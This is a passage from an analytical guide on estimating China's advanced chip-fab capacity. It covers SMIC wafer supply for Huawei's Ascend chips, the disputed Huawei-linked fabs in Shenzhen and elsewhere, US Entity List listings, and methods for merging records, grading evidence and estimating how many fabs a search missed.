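Together they need about 128,000 wafers a year, or 10,700 a month. The true figure could be much lower. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies before Huawei lost access to the foundry, and if Huawei used only those dies for its 2026 910Cs, SMIC would need to supply 4,400 wafers a month. Huawei can also sell flawed chips with the faulty parts switched off, which reduces the number of wafers it needs. The table shows why Huawei moved to smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes this strategy as a way to reach reasonable yields.

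Phones take a similar share. Huawei sells tens of millions a year, and 40 million processors at a 70 per cent yield would need about 10,000 wafers a month. That brings Huawei's total to between 15,000 and 21,000 wafers a month, not counting wafers for other companies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate limit for China than chip design. If other designers also get a meaningful share, Nikkei's figure looks too low. SemiAnalysis's 60,000 for 2026 looks high, since it would leave most of SMIC's advanced capacity to other customers, who complain of a shortage. A figure of 25,000 to 45,000 wafers a month fits the evidence best, but it depends heavily on the assumed yields.

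#### Why memory breaks the link

An estimate based only on logic wafers will overstate accelerator output if there isn't enough memory to go with them. In 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei's accelerator output in 2026. They thought CXMT would make about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, and that Huawei could not reach one million Ascends without more foreign HBM.

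Epoch's later estimate of 1.5 million units is consistent with SemiAnalysis's on Chinese HBM, because only 240,000 of those units use it. Another 750,000 are the 950PR, which has slower memory, and most of the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch took its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis.

Estimates are also hard to compare when some count dies and others count chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. Each chip holds two processor dies, so that is about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch's figure, even though the two published numbers look almost the same.

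Epoch allows five months between the start of a wafer and a finished accelerator, so the chips Huawei completed in 2026 came mostly from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. An analyst should compare those chips with the fabs that were running in those months. A 7 nm fab that started volume production in September 2026 will barely add to Huawei's output until 2027, and may not add to it even then if memory is still short.

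## Worked case: the Huawei-linked fabs

The Huawei-linked fabs are the best documented group of obscure chip plants in China, although much of the documentation is hearsay. The United States put Huawei, which designs processors for phones and AI, on the Entity List in May 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Since then, a trade association, analysts and reporters have linked Huawei to a growing number of plants registered under other names.

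It is much easier to show that these fabs exist than that Huawei runs them, because city governments hold most of the shares and people who discuss Huawei's role usually do so anonymously.

### Five plants, August 2023

In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the Washington trade body of the American chip industry. As TRT World relayed it, the SIA said that Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022 with an estimated $30 billion of state funding. Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three others. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* gave the names:

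- Fujian Jinhua, a maker of ordinary DRAM, whose fab Huawei had acquired;
- SiEn in Qingdao, a maker of power chips and of microcontrollers at 180 to 28 nm, also acquired;
- PXW in Shenzhen, which specialised in image sensors and radio chips, and which Huawei was helping to build a fab;
- Pensun in Shenzhen, with a fab for 28 and 40 nm logic, also with Huawei's help;
- SwaySure in Shenzhen, a state-backed company that would supply Huawei with memory.

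Neither account gives an address, an image or a company filing, so an analyst in 2023 had five names to investigate but no confirmed fabs to count yet.

The claim that Huawei had "acquired" two plants needed the most checking. Later reporting supports a weaker claim about Fujian Jinhua. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) treats Jinhua as a separate company that sends about 90 per cent of its output to Huawei. That gives Huawei a great deal of influence over Jinhua, but not ownership. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* reported that the city authority was thought to own all or most of each of the three Shenzhen companies.

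Even the total of five is easy to misread as eight, because Tom's Hardware wrote in 2023 that Huawei was also helping to build at least three "additional" fabs. TRT World's version has only three plants under construction in all, so the additional three are probably PXW, Pensun and SwaySure counted again.

The network was also less secret than the headlines suggested. The US government had added Jinhua to the Entity List in October 2018 and PXW in December 2022, so only Pensun, SwaySure and SiEn were not on it when Bloomberg's story appeared.

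### Two pairs of neighbours, October 2024

Patel and colleagues supplied the first public images of Pengjin's site, opposite PXW, and Pensun's new fab, beside SMIC. The images were progress on the SIA's claims, which had reached the public without any addresses.

The images can't show who owns the buildings, so the company labels have to come from land records, permits or people who know the area. Patel and colleagues inferred Huawei's control of the companies from investments, acquisitions and earlier reporting, and they called their corporate family tree incomplete. They credited Bloomberg for some of that reporting, and their $30 billion figure for Huawei's state funding matches the SIA's. An analyst should therefore treat the two sources as independent on the buildings but not on Huawei's role.

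The estimate that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024 suggests that some of these fabs were more than bare shells, but it doesn't show which ones.

Patel and colleagues also credited SwaySure with an advanced three-dimensional DRAM design. This is evidence of a research programme, but it doesn't show that SwaySure's fab was making memory, because a company can develop a memory cell in a laboratory or on another company's line years before its own fab starts production.

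### The Entity List additions, December 2024

Five weeks later BIS listed Pensun, SwaySure, SiEn and the toolmaker SiCarrier because of the risk that they would help Huawei's advanced-chip effort. The listing is the strongest official statement linking them to Huawei, but it is narrower than the press coverage, because BIS did not say Huawei owned them.

BIS presumes it will deny any licence for SiEn. It presumes the same for Pensun and SwaySure, except that it reviews items outside certain categories of advanced tools case by case. Both companies could therefore still obtain some American equipment legally, so an analyst should not assume that their construction stopped in December 2024.

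The entries also give addresses, which are more useful to a census than the reasons for listing. Pensun and SwaySure have the same address, on floors 54 to 56 of an office tower in Shenzhen's Longhua district. PXW and SiCarrier both have addresses in the Zhongke Valley industrial park in Longgang district. These overlaps are consistent with a coordinated group, but also with a common shareholder housing its start-ups together.

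An office tower doesn't contain a fab, so most of the addresses are useless for finding buildings. Two are better leads:

- Pensun's entry includes 3001 Jinxiu West Road in Pingshan district. SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary also has its listed addresses in Pingshan, which fits the image of the two fabs side by side.
- SwaySure's entry includes a science park on Guiping Road, in the Fucheng part of Longhua. The entry for another company puts Guanlan Avenue in Fucheng too, so the park is probably close to the sites that reporters visited the following spring.

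### Three sites in Guanlan, May 2025

In May 2025 the Financial Times published the most thorough investigation so far, covering three sites in Guanlan, on the northern edge of Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* reproduces its opening, which called Huawei "the key player" behind all three. The newspaper based this on several people familiar with the matter and on visits near the sites.

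The reporters compared Planet Labs satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 and saw that three large factories had gone up in the same distinctive style. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian summary, *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*, builders had finished two of the plants in 2024. Reporters near a site can see its fences, lorries and workers, but not its machines.

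The shared style suggests a common developer or designer, though not necessarily Huawei. Company records list the city's Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group as the registered owner of both SiCarrier and SwaySure, which makes it a simpler candidate. If it ordered all three factories at once, it might well have given them the same look.

Unnamed people were the only source for who ran the plants and what they would make. They said Huawei operated one site for 7 nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips, SiCarrier ran another, and SwaySure ran the third. TrendForce's summary of the investigation describes SiCarrier as a spin-off from a Huawei laboratory.

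SiCarrier makes chip-making tools and needs a cleanroom to assemble and test them. Its plant counts as a fab only if it processes wafers, and no public evidence shows that it does.

#### How the status changed in the retelling

The Financial Times wrote that Huawei was building a production line, and Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported that it was constructing the three factories. TecnoAndroid described the output as still to come. But heise reported in *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* that Huawei was understood to have put the plant into operation and was reportedly already producing 7 nm chips.

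An analyst who read only the last of these would have moved the building up by two or three stages, from fit-out or tool move-in to production, with no new evidence. The Financial Times itself reported more than a year later that Huawei's lines were only then starting up. For sites like this, analysts should base the status in the candidate file on the earliest version of the report they can find and note later retellings beside it.

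### Seven firms and 11 fabs

Later that month the South Korean trade site The Elec published a much higher count. Tsai and Li relay it in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, written for the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, along with material from the Korean site Quasarzone. In this account Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven chip companies with 11 fabs. The seven are the five the SIA had named, plus Pengjin and a Dongguan company known as DGGMT.

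Tsai and Li report that none of the seven publicly acknowledges a link to Huawei. On paper, the city of Qingdao oversees SiEn, the city of Dongguan oversees DGGMT, and Shenzhen's investment company wholly owns the four Shenzhen firms. The claim that Huawei controls them comes from unnamed industry insiders, one of whom cited talk among factory employees. Employees are well placed to know who gives them orders, but the insider's account of what they said is second-hand.

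The total of 11 fabs doesn't match the counts for individual companies. Tsai and Li give five fabs to SiEn and two each to PXW and Pensun, which makes nine. They also mention The Elec's analysis of satellite images, which gave SwaySure three. That makes 12, before adding Jinhua's working fab or any in Dongguan. Leaving out SwaySure and counting one fab each for Jinhua and DGGMT would give 11, but that is a guess, so an analyst using the total would not know which buildings to look for.

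The claims about technology are weaker still. At least five of the fabs, including sites run by SiEn and SwaySure, were supposedly capable of processes finer than 7 nm. SiEn makes chips for connected devices, and the SIA had put its finest process at 28 nm. SwaySure makes DRAM, for which node names mean something different. The newest process at SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, is only about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm process. Five obscure fabs are very unlikely to have overtaken SMIC, so the claim probably describes what the companies hope to do.

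#### Research sites that may be fabs

The Elec also counted ten research sites in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao, which would take the total to about 20. One complex in Dongguan was being built in three phases, the last estimated to cost $4.3 billion. Another had six large buildings. Some insiders thought these centres might support volume production as well as research.

The cost of that third phase makes the Dongguan complex worth investigating. The phase costs about four times the budget of Runxi's whole line in Chongqing, which was designed for 30,000 wafers a month. This doesn't prove the site has a production line, because research centres can spend heavily on other things, but the word "research" in its name isn't a good reason to rule it out.

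### Who runs the disputed Guanlan plant

The Financial Times's sources attributed one building to Huawei, while the Korean sources Tsai and Li cite thought it was probably a SwaySure plant. A year later, Stokols cautiously repeated the newspaper's version, writing that Huawei is "believed to operate" the plant.

Someone may have mistaken one building for its neighbour, which is easy to do when the factories look alike and have no signs. Both sets of sources may also have been right, because "runs" can mean several things. SwaySure could be the registered occupant of a building where Huawei owns the tools, pays the engineers or takes all the output. A construction worker would then name one company and a process engineer the other.

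Whether the occupant is Huawei or SwaySure has little effect on whether the fab is unlisted. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and SwaySure since December 2024, so both were listed by the time of the dispute. The fab would be unlisted only if the registered occupant were a separate company that BIS had not named.

The answer matters much more for AI chips. The building will make 7 nm processors if it houses Huawei's line, and DRAM if it belongs to SwaySure. A cleanroom of a given size can process roughly four to six times as many DRAM wafers as 7 nm wafers, so an analyst who assumes the wrong product would also get the number of wafers badly wrong.

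The record should read "Huawei or SwaySure, disputed" and list the product as undetermined until a permit, an acceptance report or job advertisements for the address settle the question.

### Five, three and 11

The three headline totals measure different things, so they don't show that the network shrank from five fabs in 2023 to three in 2025 and then nearly quadrupled within a month.

The SIA counted five plants in three cities and tied each plant to one named company. The Financial Times counted sites in a single district of Shenzhen, including one that belonged to a toolmaker. The Elec counted individual fabs across the country, so one company could contribute several. It counted five for SiEn alone, which accounts for much of the gap between the SIA's five and The Elec's 11.

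The totals are closer when counted by company. The SIA counted five companies and The Elec counted seven, and the two extra were Pengjin and DGGMT. Pengjin's cleanroom was still under construction in October 2024, so the SIA could reasonably have left it out the year before.

Two real disagreements remain, over who occupies the Guanlan plant and how many buildings there are in Qingdao. Tsai and Li count five in Qingdao, but no published images or permits support that figure. The Qingdao question is easier to settle, because an analyst can look for five fabs around SiEn's listed address on Shanwanghe Road.

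### The 140,000-wafer DRAM plant, July 2026

In July 2026 several outlets reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the government were planning a DRAM plant in Shenzhen with a capacity of 140,000 wafers a month. The number of reports overstates the evidence. Network World's *Huawei eying possible DRAM market entry* and *Спасибо санкциям* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, both attribute the story to an X account called SemiconductorInsider. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, named the same partners a day after iXBT. The German article *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* cited unnamed analysts and said that nobody had independently confirmed the plan.

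No one published an image, a plot number or a permit, so an analyst should record this as one claim from one anonymous source, however many outlets repeated it.

The claim may also be older than it looks. iXBT reported that a former TSMC director might run the plant and that a former head of the Japanese memory maker Elpida might become its strategic adviser. But in 2023, eeNews Europe was already linking to a story about Shenzhen recruiting a former Elpida chief for SwaySure. That was Yukio Sakamoto, who had died by 2025, according to Tsai and Li. Unless the 2026 reports meant another Elpida veteran, part of the story was several years out of date. The plan for 140,000 wafers could then be SwaySure's original project, which the earlier counts already include, so adding it as a new fab would count it twice.

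Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, told Network World he had heard that Huawei and SwaySure were working on DRAM starting at 28 nm. He thought the process could make ordinary 8-gigabit chips with reasonable yields, but doubted that it could make HBM. He didn't know how far along the companies were, but suggested that a first product would probably come by 2028.

#### What a plant of that size would need

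The number can be checked against the size and cost of other fabs. At SK Hynix's 330 square metres per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, 140,000 wafers a month would need about 46,000 square metres of cleanroom. If it were all on one floor, the roof would cover 58,000 to 92,000 square metres, two to four times the area of the main building at Chongqing. At about $80 million per 1,000 wafers a month, the tools would cost about $11 billion, more than Patel and colleagues expected the entire Huawei network to spend on foreign tools in 2024.

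CXMT has three DRAM fabs with a combined capacity of about 300,000 wafers a month, and took 9.5 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At the same revenue per wafer, 140,000 wafers a month would bring in about 4.4 per cent. Handy thought Huawei might reach 2 to 5 per cent by 2030 if the memory shortage lasted and the company expanded as fast as it could. A 28 nm line would earn less per wafer than CXMT's newer processes, so even his optimistic case probably requires most of the planned capacity to be running by then.

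The 140,000 figure is therefore possible as a final design capacity, but it is very weak evidence of what SwaySure can make now. It belongs in the candidate file as a planned capacity, with its single source cited.

### Huawei's denials

In 2023, TRT World reported that Huawei denied being a security risk. The denial addresses the reason for Huawei's Entity List entry, but not whether the company was building fabs under other names.

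Huawei's denial in the Financial Times investigation was more specific. According to TecnoAndroid, the company denied links to the start-ups SiCarrier and SwaySure, while industry experts said it supported both with investment, staff and technology. BIS also links SiCarrier to Huawei, since its entry lists the name of a Huawei department among SiCarrier's aliases. The 2026 German article on the DRAM plan said Huawei had previously rejected reports that it ran a network of state-backed fabs.

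A census should record these denials with their dates and weigh them against the evidence on each company. The denials could be accurate in a narrow legal sense, because Huawei may direct the Shenzhen firms without holding any of their shares. A denial of ownership is therefore weak evidence against control, and an insider's unsupported claim of control doesn't settle the question either. The available documents support calling the group "Huawei-linked" but not "Huawei-owned".

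### The sites in one table

The table summarizes the evidence for each site. "Images" means someone has published satellite images of the building, and the dates show how old each status is. The Dongguan and Qingdao rows may each cover several buildings.

| Company | City | Claimed product | Evidence | Status | Entity List position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | Jinjiang | 25 nm DRAM | Trade reporting; the SIA's claim that Huawei acquired it | Producing, 40,000–50,000 wpm (Nov 2026) | Listed Oct 2018 |
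| PXW | Shenzhen | Sensors and radio chips (2023), advanced logic (2024) | Images; insiders on Huawei's role | Site built or being built (Oct 2024); output unknown | Listed Dec 2022; Footnote 5 added Dec 2024 |
| Pensun | Shenzhen, Pingshan | 28 and 40 nm logic, phone chips | Images; BIS on the Huawei link | New fab building (Oct 2024); output unknown | Listed Dec 2024, with Footnote 5 |
| SwaySure | Shenzhen, Guanlan | 28 nm DRAM | Images; visits nearby; BIS on the Huawei link | Building finished 2024; line unfinished (Nov 2026) | Listed Dec 2024, with Footnote 5 |
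| Huawei or SwaySure, disputed | Shenzhen, Guanlan | 7 nm logic, or DRAM | Images; visits nearby; unnamed sources on the occupant | Line being built (May 2025) | Huawei listed May 2019; SwaySure as above |
| SiCarrier | Shenzhen, Guanlan | Chip-making tools | Images; visits nearby; BIS on the Huawei link | Building finished 2024; no evidence of wafers | Listed Dec 2024 |
| Pengjin | Shenzhen | Gallium nitride chips | Images; insiders on Huawei's role | Cleanroom under construction (Oct 2024) | Not among the Dec 2024 additions |
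| SiEn | Qingdao | Microcontrollers, power chips | Trade reporting; BIS on the Huawei link | Five fabs claimed (May 2025), none checked | Listed Dec 2024, with Footnote 5 |
| DGGMT | Dongguan | Phone chips | Insiders only | Research complex being built in phases (May 2025) | Not among the firms BIS tied to Huawei, Dec 2024 |

One source reports that SwaySure's plant was finished in 2024, and another reports that its line was under construction in November 2026. Both can be right, since a finished building may wait a long time for its tools, especially under export controls. The Elec's claim that SwaySure already "runs" three fabs fits these reports less well, unless it was counting buildings rather than working lines.

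Sources also differ on what PXW makes. In 2023 the SIA described it as making image sensors and radio chips, but a year later Patel and colleagues called it an advanced logic producer. The company may have changed its plans, or one description may be wrong. Without a permit or a chip to examine, an analyst can't include its wafers in an AI total.

### Why the number of unlisted fabs fell

On 1 December 2024, five of the seven companies in The Elec's later count were not on the Entity List: Pensun, SwaySure, SiEn, Pengjin and DGGMT. The next day only Pengjin and DGGMT were still unlisted, although no fab had closed and no building had changed hands.

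The effect is larger for an analyst who counts buildings. By Tsai and Li's figures, SiEn had five fabs, Pensun two and SwaySure three, so a single BIS rule would have removed as many as ten fabs from the unlisted total. Those figures are unreliable, and some of the fabs may not have existed yet, but the total would certainly have fallen. A chart of "unlisted Huawei-linked fabs" would have shown a sharp drop in a month when the companies were busy building.

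Conversely, the unlisted total rises by one if the network sets up a new company to take over one of these buildings, even though nobody has built anything. A census of the Huawei-linked plants should therefore report the total number of buildings alongside the number that are unlisted, and date both figures.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest recent evidence on Huawei's own logic production is the Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls* (June 2026), which drew on interviews with more than a dozen employees, business partners and industry experts. It reported that Huawei had "dedicated manufacturing lines" due to launch that year and that SMIC still led domestic production. Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The report does not settle the Guanlan dispute, because the dedicated lines could be in Huawei's own fab or a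 partner's.

SMIC still appears to make the Huawei chips on sale. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, name SMIC as the maker of the Kirin 9030 Pro, the processor in Huawei's flagship phone of late 2025. Nobody has published a teardown of a chip from a Huawei-run plant. If the lines started in 2026, chips from their first wafers would have reached products late that year at the earliest, so the lack of a teardown is only weak evidence that the lines are idle.

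The evidence on memory fabs is clearer. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Fujian Jinhua was producing, SwaySure was not, and Huawei had no memory fab of its own. It acknowledged that its information on capacity came largely from anonymous sources. It also found that Huawei ships accelerators with what Huawei calls its own HBM, and that Huawei does not say who makes this memory. That is a good reason to look for an undisclosed supplier, but Jinhua and SwaySure are poor candidates because neither appears to make HBM.

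As of December 2026, Jinhua is the only member of the group with a recent published figure for volume production. An analyst can find the three Guanlan sites and Pensun's fab in satellite images, but their output is unknown. Pengjin and DGGMT are the companies most likely to still be unlisted, and the analyst should search the current Entity List for both under their Chinese names before counting either as unlisted.

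## How the count goes wrong, and how to measure the error

Reporters and trade bodies have studied the Huawei-linked plants closely, but their totals still ranged from three to 11. A national list will have the same problem, with more sites and less press coverage. The analyst has to combine permits, company records, satellite images and news stories from different years, and many mistakes arise in matching them. The list will also miss some fabs altogether, though the analyst can estimate roughly how many.

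### Merging records into one list

A table with one row per claim works better than one with a row per fab. Each row records a single statement about a building, such as who occupies it or what it makes, with the source, its publication date and the date it describes. When the analyst finds a newer claim, they add a row and keep the old one, so anyone can see why the record changed.

The harder job is deciding which rows describe the same building, and company names are a poor guide. For example, the power-chip line in the converted car plant in Beijing's Shunyi district belongs to WeEn (瑞能微恩半导体). The company appears as 瑞能微恩半导体（北京）有限公司 in the opening form of the line's acceptance report, but the approval letter in the same file adds 科技 ("technology") to the name. A search for exact matches would treat these as two firms.

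Ignoring 科技 would fix that problem but make it harder to tell some related companies apart. For example, Yandong Microelectronics, a Beijing chipmaker, has a parent company called 北京燕东微电子股份有限公司 and a subsidiary called 北京燕东微电子科技有限公司. Yandong's environmental impact report for a 300 mm line, *基于成套国产装备的特色工艺12吋集成电路生产线项目* (October 2021), uses the two names as if they were interchangeable.

Company codes are more reliable than names for matching records. A Chinese pollutant registration number begins with the holder's 18-character company code, so WeEn's number, 91110113MA7EJQL35X001W, identifies the company whichever name the file uses. Project codes similarly link documents about the same project.

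Addresses for the same site can vary too. 燕东微电子's *8英寸集成电路研发产业化及封测平台建设项目竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2021), the acceptance report for Yandong's older 200 mm line, places the project on plot B15M1 and the company at 51 Jinghai 4th Road in Daxing district. The 300 mm report gives the same street address but places it in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, so someone sorting records by district would list one campus in two places.

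Coordinates can help match records, but Chinese maps may shift them by several hundred metres. A sensible rule is to list every pair of records within 500 metres as a possible match, but never to merge them on distance alone, since two fabs can face each other across a street. Descriptions of the surroundings are a good check. For example, Yandong's 300 mm report mentions building sites to the north and east and public green space to the south.

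Here is what part of the Yandong record might look like:

| Claim | Source | Date described |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mm line running at about 40,000 wpm, 80 per cent of its design capacity | Acceptance report | May 2021 |
| Packaging line cancelled, its building let to another company | Acceptance report | July 2021 |
| 300 mm line planned for 40,000 wpm, with construction due to end in July 2025 | Environmental impact report | October 2021 |
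| Present state of the 300 mm line | None yet | – |

The row is deliberately empty because a 2021 plan is not evidence of a working line in 2026. Yandong's parent is publicly traded, so its annual reports are the obvious place to look for an update.

#### Grading confidence

Each claim needs its own grade, because an analyst can be sure that a building exists and have little idea who runs it. Three grades are enough:

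- **High:** two independent sources agree, and at least one is an official record or an image that anyone can check.
- **Medium:** one first-hand source, such as a permit or a company filing.
- **Low:** a second-hand report or an unnamed source.

Attaching a probability to each grade lets the analyst account for uncertainty in the total. Suppose a list has 12 high-grade sites, eight medium-grade and ten low-grade, and the analyst thinks 95, 80 and 30 per cent of them, respectively, are fabs. The expected number of fabs is 11.4 + 6.4 + 3, or about 21. The total would be too high if it included all 30 sites and too low if it included only the 12 high-grade ones. The percentages start as guesses, which the analyst can correct later by checking, for example, how many medium-grade sites turned out to be fabs.

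### Five errors and their signs

#### Wrong type of plant

Beijing's environment bureau approved Yandong's 200 mm project in August 2017. The plan included a fab to make 50,000 wafers a month and a second building to package 2.36 billion chips a year. Yandong finished the second building but cancelled the packaging line and never installed its tools.

A survey based on the 2017 approval would include a packaging plant that never existed. A survey that counted every structure Yandong calls a "production building" (生产厂房) could mistakenly report two fabs.

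The sign of this error is a plant with less equipment than its permit lists. Yandong installed five cooling towers instead of the planned six, and six acid exhaust stacks instead of eight. The number of tools fell from 1,725 to 280, partly because the larger figure included packaging machines. A shortfall in cooling towers is visible in a good satellite image, but it proves only that the plan shrank; the reason is in the acceptance report. Identifying look-alikes such as LED plants also requires a document, one that names the product.

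#### Duplicates

The same fab can enter the list twice if it changes its name, if its owner resubmits a permit, or if a development zone files the paperwork before the tenant arrives. Runxi's 2021 report in Chongqing was a resubmission, so the earlier version could easily be counted as a second fab.

Two records are probably duplicates if they lie close together and their evidence never overlaps, for example if one has only permits and the other only images. A shared company code makes a duplicate more likely, though a company can have several fabs. The analyst should then look for a document that mentions both, as Yandong's 300 mm report does in its history of the site.

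Counting approvals instead of buildings also inflates the count. Yandong's approvals cover a 200 mm line, a packaging line and a 300 mm line, which looks like three plants. According to these documents, there is one fab building, with a second wafer line planned inside it.

#### Wrong owner

Yandong leased the empty packaging building to Beijing Yuxiang Electronics (北京宇翔电子), which obtained its own environmental approvals. The land record would still list Yandong. Similarly, a record of who developed the Shunyi car plant would not lead to WeEn.

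When the land record, pollutant registration and job advertisements for one address name different companies, the count may misidentify the occupant. The most recent operating document is usually the best guide, because the company that discharges waste has to register under its own name. Where good sources still conflict, as they do over the Guanlan plant in Shenzhen, the record should keep both names.

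#### Outdated status

WeEn received its approval in December 2022. A fab takes roughly 14 to 20 months to build, so a forecast made from the approval date would have predicted that the line would be ready for tools between February and August 2024. WeEn did not start work until June 2024, and it began commissioning in December 2025. Forecasts for stalled projects such as Wuhan Hongxin fail in a similar way, except that those projects never reach the next stage.

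A site's recorded status may be out of date once enough time has passed for the site to have reached the next stage. It helps to give each status an expiry date, perhaps 12 months for a site under construction and 24 months for a fab in volume production. After that date, the list should show the status as "last known" until someone checks it again.

A new document can also contain old figures. Yandong reported an actual investment of 4.8 billion yuan and a workforce of 1,830. Both figures matched the plan even though Yandong had dropped the packaging line, so it had probably copied them from the 2017 paperwork. WeEn reported its actual investment as 620 million yuan on the opening form, but a few pages later it reported 925.95 million, which was the original budget.

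Misprints are easier to catch if the analyst compares every mention of a number. One of Yandong's tables lists actual output of 60,000 wafers a year next to a plan of 600,000 and marks the result "unchanged". The figure is 600,000 everywhere else in the report. Someone who copied only that table would understate the fab's size by a factor of ten.

Readers can also mistake capacity for output, as with the "actual production capacity" on WeEn's form. The staff estimated the line's yearly chemical use by scaling up its use during the check to the design figure of 720,000 wafers. They would not have needed to scale it up if the line had been running at full rate.

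#### Many reports, one source

News stories often repeat each other, as the coverage of Huawei's supposed 140,000-wafer memory plant did. Signs of copying are identical numbers, the same unusual mistake, and later stories that add no new detail. The analyst should trace each story to its earliest version and count only the original sources.

Counting copies of one report as independent clues can greatly inflate the estimated probability that a fab exists. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 4, and an anonymous post is three times as likely to appear if the fab is real as if it is not. The post multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. If four outlets repeat the post and the analyst treats all five reports as independent, the odds become 243 to 4, or about 98 per cent, even though the repeats add no new information.

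### Using documents for the fabs that images miss

WeEn fitted its line into buildings 4, 5 and 8 of the Beijing car plant. Together they cover 13,319 square metres of ground, so an image search with a 20,000-square-metre minimum would miss them even if they were new. The line handles 150 mm wafers, so it does not belong in a count of 300 mm fabs, but a satellite search could miss a 300 mm line in the same way.

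Yandong's second line is a 300 mm example. The form lists 0 square metres of new land for it. Yandong planned to put the line in an empty area on the third floor of its existing 200 mm fab, with a core clean area of 4,385 square metres there and another 3,509 on the ground floor. Most of the supporting plant already existed.

From above, the main change would be a handful of new exhaust stacks on an old roof. Judging by the size of their scrubbers, the two acid-exhaust stacks would each be about 1.6 metres wide, or five pixels across in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. Someone comparing before-and-after images of this roof might notice the stacks, but nobody scanning a whole city would.

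Documents are the practical way to find such lines. The useful search phrases come from the two companies' own files:

| Chinese | English |
|---|---|
| 利用现有厂房 | uses an existing factory building |
| 空置区域 | empty area |
| 不新增占地 or 不新增用地 | takes no additional land |
| 改造 | conversion |
| 依托现有工程 | relies on existing facilities |

Combining one of these with 晶圆 (wafer) should exclude most ordinary factory conversions.

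Documents reveal lines that images miss, but their capacity figures can be wrong. Yandong's plan gives 40,000 wafers a month, but its 7,894 square metres would support only around 16,000 at about 500 square metres per 1,000 monthly wafers, which is typical of older chips. Part of the line may share space with the 200 mm tools, or the plan may have been optimistic. The list should record 40,000 as a planned figure with a low grade.

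### Estimating how many fabs the search missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then fishing again. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the population was in the first catch. An analyst can do the same with two independent searches for fabs. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a search of permits finds 20 fabs, a search of satellite images finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The image search found 10 of the 20 fabs in the permits, so it seems to catch about half of all fabs. If 15 is half, there are 30:

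estimated total = permits × images ÷ both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two searches together found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different fabs, so the estimate implies there are five more that neither search found.

With numbers this small, chance alone could change the estimate a lot. A standard correction for small samples gives 29.5 fabs, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about seven either way. Since the analyst has already seen 25 fabs, the plausible range is about 25 to 36.

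#### When the estimate is too low

The formula assumes that a fab missing from the permits is no harder to see in images than any other. But a secretive company may both withhold its paperwork and choose an ordinary-looking building. Suppose there are 40 fabs, 20 easy to find and 20 hard. Permits catch 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Images catch 60 per cent of the easy ones and 15 per cent of the hard ones.

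| | Fabs | In permits | In images | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Hard to find | 20 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 15 | 10.2 |

The totals are almost the same as before, 20, 15 and about 10, so the formula still gives about 30. But the true number is 40, and the searches have missed 15 fabs rather than the five the formula implies. Most of the overlap comes from fabs that are easy to find, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are. Fabs that neither search could ever find don't affect the totals, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

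Satellite images almost never reveal fabs in converted buildings, but the estimate of the total still works if permits reveal these fabs as often as others. It fails when the same fabs are hard to find in both images and permits.

#### Other ways to spoil the estimate

The estimate is very sensitive to the merging of records, because the overlap is the number at the bottom of the fraction.

| Mistake | Permits | Images | Both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
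|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Two shared fabs not recognised as the same | 20 | 15 | 8 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| Two pairs of different fabs merged by mistake | 20 | 15 | 12 | 25 | 2 |
| Three buildings in the images are not fabs | 20 | 12 | 10 | 24 | 2 |

(The last row shows the corrected figures. An analyst who left the three buildings in would report 30 when the evidence supports 24.)

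The searches also have to be independent. Looking up each permit's address in satellite images confirms candidates efficiently, but it guarantees that the two lists agree. For this estimate, the person scanning the images should not have seen the permits. Both searches need to cover the same region, period and type of fab.

A third list, perhaps of customers named in suppliers' prospectuses, would let the analyst check whether two of the searches tend to miss the same fabs. Separate estimates for large and small fabs also reduce the bias, but each group then has fewer sites and a wider margin of error.

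### Testing the method on known fabs

A more direct check is whether the method finds known fabs. Someone else lists the addresses of some known fabs and some similar factories, and gives the analyst only the cities and dates. The analyst then searches as usual. The results are the share of known fabs found and the share of other factories wrongly flagged as fabs.

Suppose the test includes 25 known fabs and the search finds 20, or 80 per cent. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 61 to 91 per cent. If the same method finds 25 fabs in a region where the number is unknown, the implied total is about 31, with a range from 27 to 41. This total is a useful check on the two-list estimate because it does not depend on the overlap between the lists.

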